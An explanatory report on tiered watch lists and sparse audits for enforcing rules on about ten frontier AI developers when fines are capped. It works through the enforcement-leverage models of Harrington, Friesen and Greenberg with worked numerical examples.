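# Tiered watch lists and sparse audits of frontier AI developers

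## Why few audits and small fines leave a regulator with a problem

A tiered watch list is a way to enforce a rule when the regulator cannot check every firm. The regulator sorts firms by their record, audits those with a poor record more often or fines them more heavily, and removes a firm from the list after an audit finds that it complies. Economists worked out the idea in the 1980s, first for income tax and then for pollution rules, and US agencies have since run similar schemes for air pollution and nuclear plants.

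*Frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would be an unusual group to sort into tiers because there are only about ten of them. Suppose a regulator can do two or three *audits* (outside checks of whether a firm follows a rule) a year, and the law caps the fine for a violation. Would sorting the ten firms into tiers get more compliance from those audits than choosing firms at random?

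### When a fine is worth risking

Take a firm that treats fines as one more cost of doing business. Breaking the rule saves it an amount c in each period, which is its *compliance cost*. If it breaks the rule, an audit arrives with probability p and brings a fine F, so a violation costs it pF on average. A firm that weighs only this period, and cares only about averages, complies if

c ≤ pF.

Deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Jeremy Bentham had the core of this idea in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form in a 1968 article, reprinted as Becker (1974) in *Crime and Punishment*. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives a simple illustration, in which a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as well as a $100 fine that is certain.

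In the laboratory study *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), compliance costs 200 and the fine is 300. The firm complies only if 200 ≤ 300p, so p, the chance of an audit, has to be at least two in three every period.

Economists usually start from *flat auditing*, in which the regulator audits every firm with the same probability, whatever its record. To give each of ten identical developers a two-in-three chance of an audit each year, the regulator would need twenty audits every three years. With two or three audits a year, the expected fine is between 60 and 90, and all ten developers break the rule. They still break it at six audits a year, because the expected fine of 180 is less than the 200 it costs to comply. If compliance cost 375, they would break the rule even if an audit were certain, because the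 fine is only 300.

Real firms differ in what compliance costs them, so they don't all start complying at the same expected fine. As Heyes (1998) set out in *Making Things Stick*, the compliance rate is then the share of firms whose cost is below the expected fine. Across thousands of factories, a few more audits usually raise compliance a little. With only ten developers, going from two audits a year to three raises the expected fine from 60 to 90, but this changes compliance only if some developer's cost lies between those two figures.

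A regulator can do better without looking at anyone's record by concentrating its audits on an arbitrary subset of developers. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) mention this approach in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, with a subset such as taxpayers whose names begin with certain letters. In the ten-developer example, the regulator could name three developers and audit each with probability two in three, which takes two audits a year on average. Those three would comply and the other seven never would. Singling out developers arbitrarily would be hard to defend in public, but the resulting 30% compliance is a fairer benchmark for tiers than the zero compliance under flat auditing.

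### Why the regulator cannot simply raise the fine

If the law allowed fines of any size, a regulator would not need tiers. With two audits a year and ten developers, it could set the fine at 1,000, and the expected fine would be 200. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that many combinations of audit rate and fine deter equally well, but only the audits cost money, so the cheapest policy for firms that care only about averages is the highest possible fine and correspondingly few audits. The problem therefore arises only if there is a *fine cap*, K, the largest fine the law allows for one detected violation. The fine F can then be at most K, and the lowest flat audit rate that deters violations is c divided by K.

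Statutes are the most visible source of caps on fines. Cason and Gangadharan mention US states that limit penalties for environmental violations to, for example, $5,000 a day. The Connecticut General Statutes (2019), under *Penalties for violations*, cap fines for knowing or criminally negligent breaches of air pollution rules at $25,000 a day, rising to $50,000 a day after a second conviction. This is already a small tier system, since the maximum penalty depends on the violator's record. Laws on frontier AI also contain caps.

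Courts and politics often hold fines well below what a statute permits. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington 1988), the founding paper on tiers in pollution control, notes that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair." Audits also make mistakes, and wrongly imposing a huge fine on an innocent firm is much worse than wrongly imposing a small one. Heyes counts this among the main reasons legislators and judges refuse regulators draconian powers. Stigler adds that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars has no reason to stop at five dollars. Similarly, a developer that faces the maximum fine for filing a report late has little reason not to falsify the report as well.

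A firm's wealth also limits fines, since a regulator can't collect more than the firm owns. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes large corporations that moved their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets, apparently to keep the parent's money out of reach. Statutory caps on fines will presumably be far below what the biggest AI companies could pay.

### Why audits are scarce

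Stigler's explanation is that enforcement costs money, and societies buy only as much of it as they think they can afford. That is usually very little. In the *Ecology Law Quarterly*, Short, Toffel and colleagues describe regulators' resources as "wildly inadequate to the task" and the odds that any one firm will face enforcement as vanishingly low.

Frontier developers are hard to audit for reasons other than money. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors therefore need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff. Developers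 that grant such access today mostly do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they have a good deal of influence over timing, scope and publication. Audits also can't become routine until there are more competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible, including the only level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Findings also go out of date because the systems keep changing, so a conclusion that was right on the day of the audit can mislead within days or weeks.

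No one has published a figure for how many such audits a regulator could manage in a year. Two or three is an assumption, though it seems reasonable for audits this deep.

The regulator could do many shallow audits instead, but each could miss violations. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given deficient control is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 per audit, and about 0.69 over three yearly audits. So p in the deterrence condition has to be the chance that the regulator catches the violation, which is smaller than the chance of an audit. If the regulator audits a developer one year in four and each audit catches a violation 32% of the time, the developer's yearly risk of being caught is 8%. With a fine of 300, the expected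 fine is 24 per year.

Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes's 2000 review describes a model in which more frequent inspections lead firms to invest in doing so, while more thorough inspections lead them to be more transparent. This is a reason to prefer a few thorough audits, but audits would then still be scarce.

### Compliance that seemed too high

By this arithmetic, small fines and rare inspections (the usual word for audits in pollution studies) should produce widespread violation. But economists who looked at US environmental enforcement in the 1980s thought they saw high compliance. Russell, Harrington and Vaughn (1986) argued in a book that regulators could achieve it on tight budgets. In a 1988 paper, Harrington stated the puzzle in the form that became standard.

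The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it observed, and a violator it did pursue could expect a penalty that was small compared with the cost of compliance. Firms nevertheless complied a significant portion of the time. *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) calls this the *Harrington paradox*. Connecticut was a typical case in Harrington's survey. In an average year the state knew of about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which comes to less than $6 per known violation. Whether compliance was as high as reported is disputed, partly because agencies count a plant as compliant until somebody shows that it isn't.

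If the high compliance was real, several things might explain it. Heyes lists managers with a conscience, firms that overestimate their chances of getting caught, and the risk of losing customers and investors over a conviction. Heyes and Rickman's explanation is a tacit bargain across rules. Suppose compliance costs a firm 15 under each of two rules, and the most it can lose for breaking either one is 10. It will break both and pay 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, pays 15, and complies with one rule instead of neither.

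### Sorting firms by their record

Harrington's explanation was that the agency deals with the same firm repeatedly and remembers past audits. He built on earlier models of tax enforcement by Greenberg and by Landsberger and Meilijson. In the simplest version of his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the *base tier* get few audits and face light fines or none, while firms on the *watch list* get more audits, heavier fines, or both. A firm that fails an audit in the base tier moves to the watch list, and a listed firm that passes one has a chance of returning to the base tier.

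Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes the two incentives as a stick and a carrot. The stick is the stricter treatment on the list, and the carrot is the chance to get off it, which the one-period condition leaves out. A listed firm that breaks the rule risks the fine and also gives up its chance of release. In one of Cason and Gangadharan's cases, a listed firm faces an audit half the time and a fine of 300, so its expected fine is 150, less than the 200 that compliance costs. Complying can still be cheaper if a clean audit is likely to end the strict treatment, because the value of release makes up the missing 50.

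Economists call this effect *enforcement leverage*. It is the extra compliance a regulator gains when today's audit result changes how strictly it treats the firm later. The regulator gains this compliance without raising the cap on fines or auditing more often, because each audit affects the firm for more than one period.

The argument works only if firms care about what happens to them next year. A developer racing to release its next model may not care much, and one that already expects strict treatment for other reasons has less to gain from a clean audit. Papers in this field use different letters for the same quantities, so the table uses one set.

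| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c | compliance cost | what a firm saves in one period by breaking the rule |
| F | fine | what a firm pays for one detected violation, at most K |
| K | fine cap | the largest fine the law allows for one detected violation |
| p | flat audit rate | the chance of an audit in one period when every firm faces the same chance |
| p1, p2 | audit rates | the chance of an audit in one period, in the base tier and on the watch list |
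| u | exit probability | the chance that a listed firm returns to the base tier after a clean audit |
| Z | compliance rate | the share of firms, or of time, in compliance |
| β | discount factor | the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to next period's costs relative to this period's |
| S | listing cost | what being on the watch list costs a firm each period even if it complies |
| m | miss rate | the chance that an audit clears a violator |
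| α | false-positive rate | the chance that an audit flags a compliant firm |

Evidence on whether people and firms respond to tiers in this way comes from laboratory experiments with paid volunteers, pollution enforcement records that include a federal watch list under the US Clean Air Act, and the oversight of American nuclear plants. None of it is about AI, and most of the field evidence is about industries with far more than ten firms.

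## Two groups, and how moving between them raises compliance

Harrington's 1988 model follows one regulator and one firm over many periods. As Friesen restates it, the firm has already bought the equipment it needs to meet the rule, and c is the cost per period of running it properly. Each period, the firm either complies or doesn't. The regulator knows c, the firm knows how the regulator treats each tier, and an audit always shows whether the firm is complying. The same algebra describes many identical firms, with Z as a share of firms instead of a share of time. Assuming identical firms with known costs is a large simplification, and Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the results do not necessarily hold without it.

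### The rules and the firm's four strategies

The regulator sets the audit rates p1 and p2, the fines F1 and F2, and the exit probability u. Everything else follows from these choices.

| Where the firm is | What happens this period | Fine | Where the firm is next period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base tier | No audit | None | Base tier |
| Base tier | An audit finds compliance | None | Base tier |
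| Base tier | An audit finds a violation | F1 | Watch list |
| Watch list | No audit | None | Watch list |
| Watch list | An audit finds compliance | None | Base tier with probability u, otherwise watch list |
| Watch list | An audit finds a violation | F2 | Watch list |

A firm can't get off the list just by waiting. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008), which builds on Harrington's model, states explicitly that a facility stays in its group if it isn't inspected.

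The firm's future costs depend only on its current tier and what it does from now on. So its best plan is a fixed choice in each tier of whether to comply, which leaves four strategies: always comply, never comply, comply only on the watch list, or comply only in the base tier.

The numbers in Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory study make a convenient example. Each period, the regulator audits 20% of base-tier firms and 50% of listed firms. The fine is 50 in the base tier and 300 on the list. The discount factor β is 0.9, so a cost of 100 next period counts the same as a cost of 90 now. Suppose a firm's compliance cost is 200 and u is 0.9, so that nine in ten clean audits end in release.

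Two of the strategies are easy to price. A firm that always complies pays 200 every period, and a stream of 200s discounted at 0.9 is worth 200/(1 − 0.9) = 2,000. A firm that never complies and starts on the list expects to pay 0.5 × 300 = 150 every period, worth 1,500 in all. To price the strategy of complying only on the watch list, write E1 for the firm's total discounted cost starting in the base tier and E2 for its total cost starting on the list. Each equals this period's cost plus the discounted cost of wherever the firm ends up:

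E1 = p1F1 + β[(1 − p1)E1 + p1E2]

E2 = c + β[p2uE1 + (1 − p2u)E2]

Solving the two equations gives E1 = 599 and E2 = 877. The table, derived here from these equations and the matching ones for the other strategies, shows the same firm's total cost when release is likely and when it is unlikely.

| Strategy | u = 0.9, starting in the base tier | u = 0.9, starting on the list | u = 0.1, starting in the base tier | u = 0.1, starting on the list |
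| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only on the watch list | 599 | 877 | 1,152 | 1,737 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Comply only in the base tier | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

When a clean audit is likely to lead to release from the watch list, a firm's cheapest strategy by a wide margin is to comply only while on the list. When only one clean audit in ten leads to release, the firm does better by never complying, even though the audits and fines are the same.

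Harrington proved, in the first lemma of his paper, that complying only in the base tier is never a firm's best strategy. A firm that does this never changes tier, because it never fails an audit in the base tier and never passes one on the list. It therefore pays c forever if it starts in the base tier, or p2F2 forever if it starts on the list. If c is smaller, the firm should comply on the list as well. Otherwise, it should stop complying in the base tier.

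### Why a listed firm complies when the fine is too small

The expected fine on the list falls 50 short of the firm's compliance cost, so the prospect of release has to make up the difference. If the firm would otherwise violate forever, release cuts its expected fine from 150 per period to 0.2 × 50 = 10, a saving of 140. The saving lasts until an audit catches the firm again, which has a one-in-five chance of happening each period. With that chance and discounting included, the stay in the base tier is worth 1/(1 − β + βp1) = 1/0.28, or about 3.6 periods of savings, so release is worth 140/0.28 = 500. A period of compliance gives the firm a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of release starting next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500 = 202.5 today.

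Complying is therefore worth 150 in avoided fines plus 202.5 in expected release, or 352.5 in total. Any listed firm whose compliance cost is below 352.5 will comply. In general the threshold is

Q2 = p2F2 + βp2u(p2F2 − p1F1)/(1 − β + βp1).

The first term is the ordinary expected fine and the rest is enforcement leverage. If u falls to 0.1, the chance of release per period drops from 0.45 to 0.05, the leverage term shrinks to 22.5, and Q2 is 172.5. A firm with a cost of 200 then stays on the list and risks the fines.

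The threshold for complying in the base tier is much simpler:

Q1 = p1F1.

In the example it is 10. Friesen shows that a firm's behavior depends on how its cost c compares with the two thresholds, Q1 and Q2. If c is at most Q1, the firm always complies. If c is between Q1 and Q2, it violates in the base tier and complies on the watch list. If c is above Q2, it never complies.

Every firm with middling costs breaks the rule in the base tier and obeys it on the watch list. An audit in the base tier can put a violating firm on the list, but the firm would then start paying the same 200 a period that it would have paid by complying all along. By violating now, it saves 200 at once, risks an average fine of 10, and has a 20% chance of having to start paying 200 next period. Cason and Gangadharan call this outcome ironic, because the "good guys" in the lightly audited group are the ones that gain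 by cheating.

### How much compliance the audits buy

The compliance rate is then just the share of firms on the list. In the example with u = 0.9, a firm stays in the base tier for five periods on average before an audit catches it, and stays on the list for 1/0.45, or about 2.2 periods. It complies for 2.2 periods out of every 7.2, which is 31% of the time. The general formula, which Cason and Gangadharan state in terms of the violation rate, is

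Z = p1/(p1 + p2u).

The regulator audits each base-tier firm 0.2 times per period and each listed firm 0.5 times, for an average of 0.29 audits per firm. The tiers produce leverage because, under flat auditing at that average rate, the expected fine would be only 88 and no firm with a compliance cost of 200 would comply.

By this report's calculation from the model, though, a regulator with these settings would get more compliance by dropping its tiers and auditing an arbitrary, fixed subset of firms at the two-in-three rate. Its 0.29 audits per firm would cover 44% of firms, and those firms would always comply.

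In the most efficient settings, a listed firm only just prefers to comply. Cason and Gangadharan avoided such settings because earlier experiments had shown that participants need more than a marginal incentive to learn the best strategy. Their settings are inefficient mainly because u is far higher than it needs to be for a cost of 200. A listed firm with that cost complies as long as u is at least 2/9, or about 0.22. At exactly 2/9, a firm stays on the list for nine periods on average instead of 2.2, so compliance rises to 64%. Audits also rise, because listed firms get more of them, but only to 0.39 per firm. With that many audits, a fixed subset would yield 59% compliance, so the tiers now do slightly better.

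A low exit probability u keeps firms on the list, where they comply, but it also makes release a weaker reward. At u = 0.1, a firm would comply 80% of the time if its compliance cost c were at most 172.5. A firm with a cost of 200 would never comply, so a regulator that underestimates c can end up with no compliance.

### The best settings

Fines are free to the regulator in this model and audits are not, so it should use fines to make the two tiers as different as possible. Friesen confirms Harrington's choice of no fine for a first violation (F1 = 0) and the largest legal fine for a violation while on the list (F2 = K). Leniency in the base tier is part of the incentive, because a listed firm hopes to return to it. In the example with u = 0.9, setting the base-tier fine to zero would raise Q2 from 352.5 to 367, while raising the fine to 300 would lower Q2 to 280.

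Heyes concludes from this that letting private citizens sue polluters, as several US environmental laws do, could reduce compliance when the regulator uses tiers. Suits over violations that the regulator deliberately leaves unpunished make the base tier less attractive. The usual view, that citizen suits add to the deterrent effect of public enforcement, holds when the regulator audits at random.

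With F1 = 0 and F2 = K, the formulas simplify a great deal if firms are very patient, meaning that β is close to 1. The following steps are derived here. The threshold becomes

Q2 = p2K(1 + p2u/p1).

The compliance rate is Z = p1/(p1 + p2u), and turning it upside down gives 1/Z = 1 + p2u/p1. That is the expression in brackets, so

Q2 = p2K/Z.

The regulator wants listed firms to comply with as few audits as possible, so it sets Q2 equal to c, which gives p2 = cZ/K. Flat, one-tier auditing would need a rate of c/K, so if the target is half compliance, the regulator can audit the watch list half as often.

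Counting all the audits takes one more step. Listed firms use p2Z audits per firm in the whole population. In the base tier every firm is violating, so every audit there sends a firm to the list. Over the long run the number of firms entering the list equals the number leaving, which is p2uZ per firm, and so the base tier uses p2uZ audits. The total is

audits per firm = p2Z(1 + u) = (1 + u)cZ²/K.

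As u gets small, this approaches cZ²/K. A fixed subset needs cZ/K, since the regulator audits a share Z of the firms at the rate c/K. So at best, the tiers need Z times as many audits as the fixed subset. If u were 1, they would need fewer audits than the fixed subset only for targets below 50%.

Firms aren't infinitely patient. Friesen gives the settings that minimise audits in Harrington's scheme for any discount factor, and the audit rate on the list is

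p2 = cZ/K + (1 − Z)√(c(1 − β)/(βK)).

The second term is due to impatience and disappears as β approaches 1. The table, derived for this report, shows audits per firm per period when c is two-thirds of K, as with a cost of 200 and a fine of 300.

| Compliance target | Fixed subset | Two tiers, very patient firms, small u | Two tiers, β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
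| 90% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At 50% compliance, the saving in audits falls from half to under a fifth when firms discount by 10% a period. The ideal scheme uses a tiny release probability u and very few base-tier audits, so a firm waits a long time for release and then spends a long time in the base tier. A firm with that discount rate doesn't care enough about the distant reward to comply now. The regulator has to make release more likely, with about one clean audit in six leading to it in the 50% case, and then use audits to find violators and put them back on the list. If a period is a year, as it might be for deep audits of AI companies, β = 0.9 is more realistic than β close to 1.

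Tiers can produce some compliance where no amount of flat auditing would produce any. If c is larger than the fine cap, for example 375 against a cap of 300, a firm won't comply even when an audit is certain, so auditing a fixed subset is useless. Heyes points out that a tiered regime can still induce such a firm to comply some of the time. Since p2 = cZ/K and p2 cannot exceed 1, compliance cannot exceed K/c, which is 80% here. With β = 0.9, half compliance would take many audits, 0.47 per firm, and firms on the list would face an 81% chance of an audit each period.

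Economists have objected that tiers can save audits without saving money overall. Friesen reports Harford and Harrington's 1991 criticism that tiers make identical firms control their pollution by different amounts. Each further cut usually costs a firm more, so the same total cut would cost less if the firms shared it equally. Harford and Harrington still concluded that, once the standard is fixed, treating firms according to their record is the cheapest way to reach a given level of compliance. According to Heyes, they also found that a regulator that can adjust the standard as well will often reach a given level of pollution control at a lower total cost with tiers than without.

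### Why two tiers save nothing at full compliance

The last row of the table holds for any discount factor and any choice of p2, F2 and u. For every firm to comply all the time, firms in the base tier must comply, and the threshold there, Q1 = p1F1, doesn't depend on the watch list. The largest possible F1 is K, so p1 has to be at least c/K, which is the flat audit rate.

Friesen explains that a firm that always complies loses nothing by being listed, because it pays c each period in either tier. A harsher list, with F2 raised from 300 to 3,000, would not change this, because a firm that complies whenever it is listed never pays F2. The worst that listing can do to such a firm is force it to comply, so the threat of being listed gives it no reason to start complying early.

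This is also why the savings fade as the target rises towards 100%. The compliant firms are the ones on the list, so 90% compliance means nine in ten firms are on it at any time. The regulator then has to audit listed firms at a rate of at least 0.60, compared with 0.67 under flat auditing, and few firms are left in the base tier to save audits on. The reward for good behaviour also shrinks, because a firm released from the list will soon be back on it.

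This result depends on the assumption that being on the list costs a complying firm nothing beyond c. It need not hold for schemes that attach a separate listing cost S or add a third tier from which firms cannot return.

How much this matters depends on the compliance rate the regulator needs. Friesen expects regulators to aim for full or nearly full compliance where violations threaten public health, as with toxic substances, and to accept less where the harm is smaller. Two tiers of Harrington's kind therefore help most with rules whose violation does the least harm. For safety rules on the most capable AI systems, where a single violation might do great harm, half compliance would be a poor result even if it took few audits.

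### Entry to the list by lottery

Harrington assumed that firms should enter the list when an audit catches them violating. Friesen asked whether that rule is best by letting the regulator choose every probability of moving between tiers, including for unaudited firms. Harrington's scheme and flat auditing are both special cases of this set-up.

The best scheme Friesen found has no audits in the base tier. Each period the regulator moves some base-tier firms to the watch list at random, without looking at their records. It audits listed firms with probability p2, fines violators K, and releases a firm only when an audit finds it complying.

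This works because the base-tier audits in Harrington's scheme produce no information. The regulator already knows that every firm there is violating, since it knows c and set the incentives itself. The audits only move firms to the list at a certain rate, and a lottery can do that without auditing anyone. The lottery also lets the regulator set u to 1. Under Harrington's rules, a high u means that firms leave the list quickly and the regulator must run more base-tier audits to refill it. The lottery refills the list without those audits, so the regulator can offer certain release for a clean audit, which is the strongest reward available.

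For very patient firms, the lottery needs cZ²/K audits per firm. Harrington's scheme approaches that figure only as u goes to zero. The lottery's advantage is larger when firms are impatient, because release comes sooner. With c at two-thirds of K, β = 0.9 and a target of 50%, the lottery needs 0.19 audits per firm, by this report's calculation from Friesen's formulas. Harrington's scheme needs 0.27 and a fixed subset needs 0.33.

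The saving is available only for modest targets. One clean audit releases a firm to the base tier for at least one period, so high compliance requires long stays on the list, and therefore rare audits. For a firm to comply 90% of the time, it must spend nine periods on the list for each period off it, so an audit can reach it only once in nine periods on average. The expected fine on the list is then 33. Even with the prospect of release, only firms with compliance costs below about 37 would comply, which is far short of 200.

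Friesen expresses the limit as a condition on costs. In the notation used here, the lottery can reach a target Z above one half only if

c ≤ K(1 − Z)(Z + β(1 − Z))/Z².

With a cost of 200, a cap of 300 and β = 0.9, the highest compliance rate that satisfies the condition is 68% (derived here). Above that, the regulator has to go back to listing firms based on their record. Friesen finds that this works for a wider range of targets but requires more audits. At 100%, the regulator can do no better than flat auditing.

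A lottery would also be hard to present as a watch list, since a firm could be listed without anyone having found a fault. And the regulator would rely entirely on its estimate of c to judge what unlisted firms were doing. If some were complying, or were breaking the rule in ways the regulator had not foreseen, it would not find out until the lottery listed them and an audit followed.

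## How tiers could reach high compliance

Two tiers save no audits at full compliance because a firm that always complies loses nothing when the regulator lists it. A regulator that wants nearly every firm to comply has to give base-tier firms something to lose. It could add a third tier, worse than the watch list, that firms can never leave. Or it could make the watch list itself burdensome, even for firms that behave well while on it.

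### A top tier with no way out

The first idea comes from work on income tax. Landsberger and Meilijson's *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system* (1982) studied a tax authority that treats people according to their past audits. Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) used three groups of taxpayers.

| Group | Size | Chance of an audit | After a clean audit | After a failed audit |
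| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Small | Moderate | Stays | Moves to the second group |
| Second | Large | Small | Moves to the first group | Moves to the third group |
| Third | Empty in theory | Certain | Stays | Stays |

The first group resembles Harrington's base tier, since a violation there leads only to a demotion. The second resembles his watch list in that firms comply there, but it differs in that it contains almost all firms and audits are rare.

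Suppose compliance costs 1 per period and the fine is also 1 in every group. The regulator audits half of the first group each period and 2% of the second. Firms in the first group cheat, since the worst that can happen is a fine and a move to the second group. Firms in the second group comply, because a failed audit there would put them in the third group for good. Each period, half of the first group fails an audit and moves to the second, while 2% of the second group passes an audit and moves back. These flows balance when the second group is 25 times the size of the first, so about 96% of firms comply and the regulator audits about 4% of firms per period. If the regulator instead audited all firms at the same rate, it would have to audit every firm in every period to induce compliance, because the fine is no larger than the compliance cost.

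Auditing the second group less often raises compliance, because firms comply while they are in that group and leave it only by passing an audit. If the regulator audits only 1% of the second group per period, 98% of firms comply and the regulator audits 2% of all firms per period. Greenberg used this effect to show that a tax authority with any budget can make evasion as low as it likes, provided that taxpayers discount the future little enough.

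That proviso is hard to meet. A firm that cheats in the second group saves 0.98 on average this period, which is the compliance cost of 1 less an expected fine of 0.02. Its choice affects its future only if it is audited, which has a 2% chance of happening. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if being in the first group instead of the third is worth at least 0.98/0.02 = 49. In the third group the firm pays 1 every period forever. Outside the third group, it saves only during occasional spells in the first group, each of which lasts two periods on average and saves it 1 in total. These spells come about once every 52 periods, so the firm has to care about savings spread over some 2,500 periods. Solving the model exactly gives a discount factor β of at least 0.9996.

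If a period is a year, no company is patient enough to have a discount factor (β) of 0.9996. A firm that discounts by 10% a year has that β only if a period is about a day and a half. Auditing 4% of firms every day and a half means auditing each firm roughly ten times a year on average.

The permanent tier also saves audits when the regulator aims for lower compliance. Suppose the compliance cost is 200, the fine cap is 300 and β is 0.9, as in the two-tier example, and the regulator waives the fine in the first of the three groups. Getting half the firms to comply then takes 0.14 audits per firm per period, compared with 0.27 under Harrington's two tiers. But at that discount factor, Greenberg's rules can't get compliance above about 80%, which takes 0.41 audits per firm. The 96% in the first example depends on firms having nearly unlimited patience.

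### False alarms fill the top tier

All of this assumes that audits never make mistakes. Harrington considered permanently monitoring second-time violators in a third group, but thought this unrealistic. Cohen's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (1998) summarizes the objection that if there is any chance of a false positive, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and monitoring costs become astronomical. Cason and Gangadharan make the same point and add that two-tier schemes don't have this problem, since firms can leave the list.

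How fast this happens depends on the false-positive rate α, the chance that an audit flags a compliant firm. If α is 1% in the first example, a firm in the second group that always complies lasts about 5,200 periods before a mistaken audit puts it in the top tier. After about 550 periods, a tenth of all firms are in the top tier. The regulator has to audit those firms every period, so the average number of audits per firm each period has risen from 0.04 to 0.13.

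False positives also weaken the threat. A firm complies in the second group to protect its future spells in the first, so it has less reason to comply if it expects a mistaken audit to end those spells anyway. At a false-positive rate (α) of 5%, it can expect savings worth only 19 before that happens, less than the 49 needed to make compliance worthwhile, so even a perfectly patient firm would cheat. In this example, the scheme fails once α exceeds about 2%, a demanding limit for any audit that involves judgment.

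In a 1990 reply, the economist Clifford Russell kept the third group but gave firms an "escape probability", a chance of leaving it, which Cohen describes as a compromise. The stay in the group has to be long enough that firms want to avoid it but short enough that the regulator can afford it. Russell allowed for measurement error and, according to Liu's *Essays on Environmental Policies Under Incomplete Enforcement* (2008), concluded that three groups still save on enforcement costs.

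The example supports him, though with much smaller savings. Assume that α is still 1%, firms are very patient, and constant auditing in the top tier catches its own mistakes. If the regulator still audits 2% of the second group, a stay in the top tier has to last about 5,100 periods on average to deter anyone. About half of all firms are then in the top tier, and the regulator does 0.51 audits per firm. A better policy is to audit 5% of the second group and let firms out of the top tier after about 500 periods. That puts 19% of firms in the top tier and gets 93% compliance for 0.26 audits per firm. Auditing a fixed subset of firms every period would take 0.93 audits per firm to match that, while the error-free version of Greenberg's scheme took 0.04. Measurement error therefore removes most of the advantage expected from a permanent tier, but a good deal remains.

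Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, returned to two groups and let measurement errors affect both the fines and the moves between groups. He found that sorting firms by their record can still achieve a lower social cost than treating them all alike, and that the regulator should probably set fines at the maximum in both groups. Harrington had recommended no fine for a first violation. This difference is easier to explain when being on the list also burdens compliant firms.

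### A watch list that costs something in itself

Suppose being on the watch list costs a firm S per period whether or not it complies, on top of its compliance cost c. S could come from lost government business or a stricter reporting regime. The rest of the set-up is Harrington's, and audits are error-free for now.

Consider a firm that always complies, and write D for everything it loses, now and later, by being on the list instead of in the base tier. It loses S this period. Next period it is still on the list unless an audit has released it, and the chance of release is p2u, the audit rate on the list times the exit probability. So

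D = S + β(1 − p2u)D, which gives D = S/(1 − β + βp2u).

Now let this firm consider breaking the rule once in the base tier. It saves c. With probability p1 an audit catches it, and it pays the fine F1 and starts next period on the list, which costs it D. Complying is the better choice if

c ≤ p1(F1 + βD).

In the two-tier model this condition was c ≤ p1F1. The new term, βD, is the discounted loss from being listed, which is why a lightly audited base tier can comply in full.

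If c = 200, F1 = 300, β = 0.9 and p1 = 0.1, the regulator audits each base-tier firm once every ten periods on average, and the expected fine is only 30. The firm then complies only if D, the total cost of being listed, is at least about 1,890. The listing cost per period needed to reach that total depends on how quickly a firm can get off the list.

| Chance of release per period (p2u) | Average time on the list | Listing cost S needed per period |
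| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 1,040 |
| 0.25 | 4 periods | 610 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 360 |
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 270 |

A regulator that can impose only a mild burden on listed firms can compensate by keeping them on the list longer. Each added year deters less than the one before, because firms discount later years. Even a permanent listing would need an S of about 190.

Exit can't be too slow, either, because listed firms must have a reason to comply as well. As in the two-tier model, the fine and the prospect of release together have to outweigh the compliance cost:

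c ≤ p2(F2 + βuD).

With F2 = 300 and p2 = 0.5, the prospect of release again has to make up a shortfall of 50. That requires a release chance of at least 0.03 per period, or an average stay of no more than about 34 periods. If the regulator never releases firms from the list, it has to audit them two-thirds of the time, as under flat auditing.

When both conditions hold, every firm complies and the list is empty. The regulator does 0.1 audits per firm per period, compared with the 0.67 needed under flat auditing. Auditing the base tier more often also reduces the burden the list must impose. S can be as low as 150 at p1 = 0.2 and p2u = 0.1, but must be about 780 at p1 = 0.05.

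Listing in effect lets the regulator exceed the fine cap. A firm caught once by an audit loses 300 in fines and 1,700 in discounted listing costs. The total of 2,000 equals the fine that would have deterred it at a one-in-ten audit rate (200/0.1). Legislators who capped the fine because they feared excessive penalties have the same reason to limit S. One advantage of listing over a large fine is that a clean audit can end it, so a firm listed by mistake doesn't bear the whole cost.

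The best fine for a first violation, F1, also changes. Base-tier firms are supposed to comply here, so a higher listing cost must offset any reduction in F1. The regulator should therefore set F1 at the cap, which agrees with Harford's result.

### The same list with audits that make mistakes

Once audits clear some violators, at the miss rate m, as well as flagging some compliant firms, the condition for base-tier compliance becomes

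c ≤ p1(1 − m − α)(F1 + βD),

where

D = [S + α(p2F2 − p1F1)]/(1 − β + β[p2u(1 − α) + p1α]).

The factor 1 − m − α is the amount by which a violation raises a firm's probability of failing an audit, since a violator fails with probability 1 − m and a compliant firm with probability α. If an audit fails 80% of violators and 5% of compliant firms, the factor is 0.75, and the deterrent is a quarter weaker than it would be with an error-free audit. If an audit fails both equally often, it deters no one, however large the penalties.

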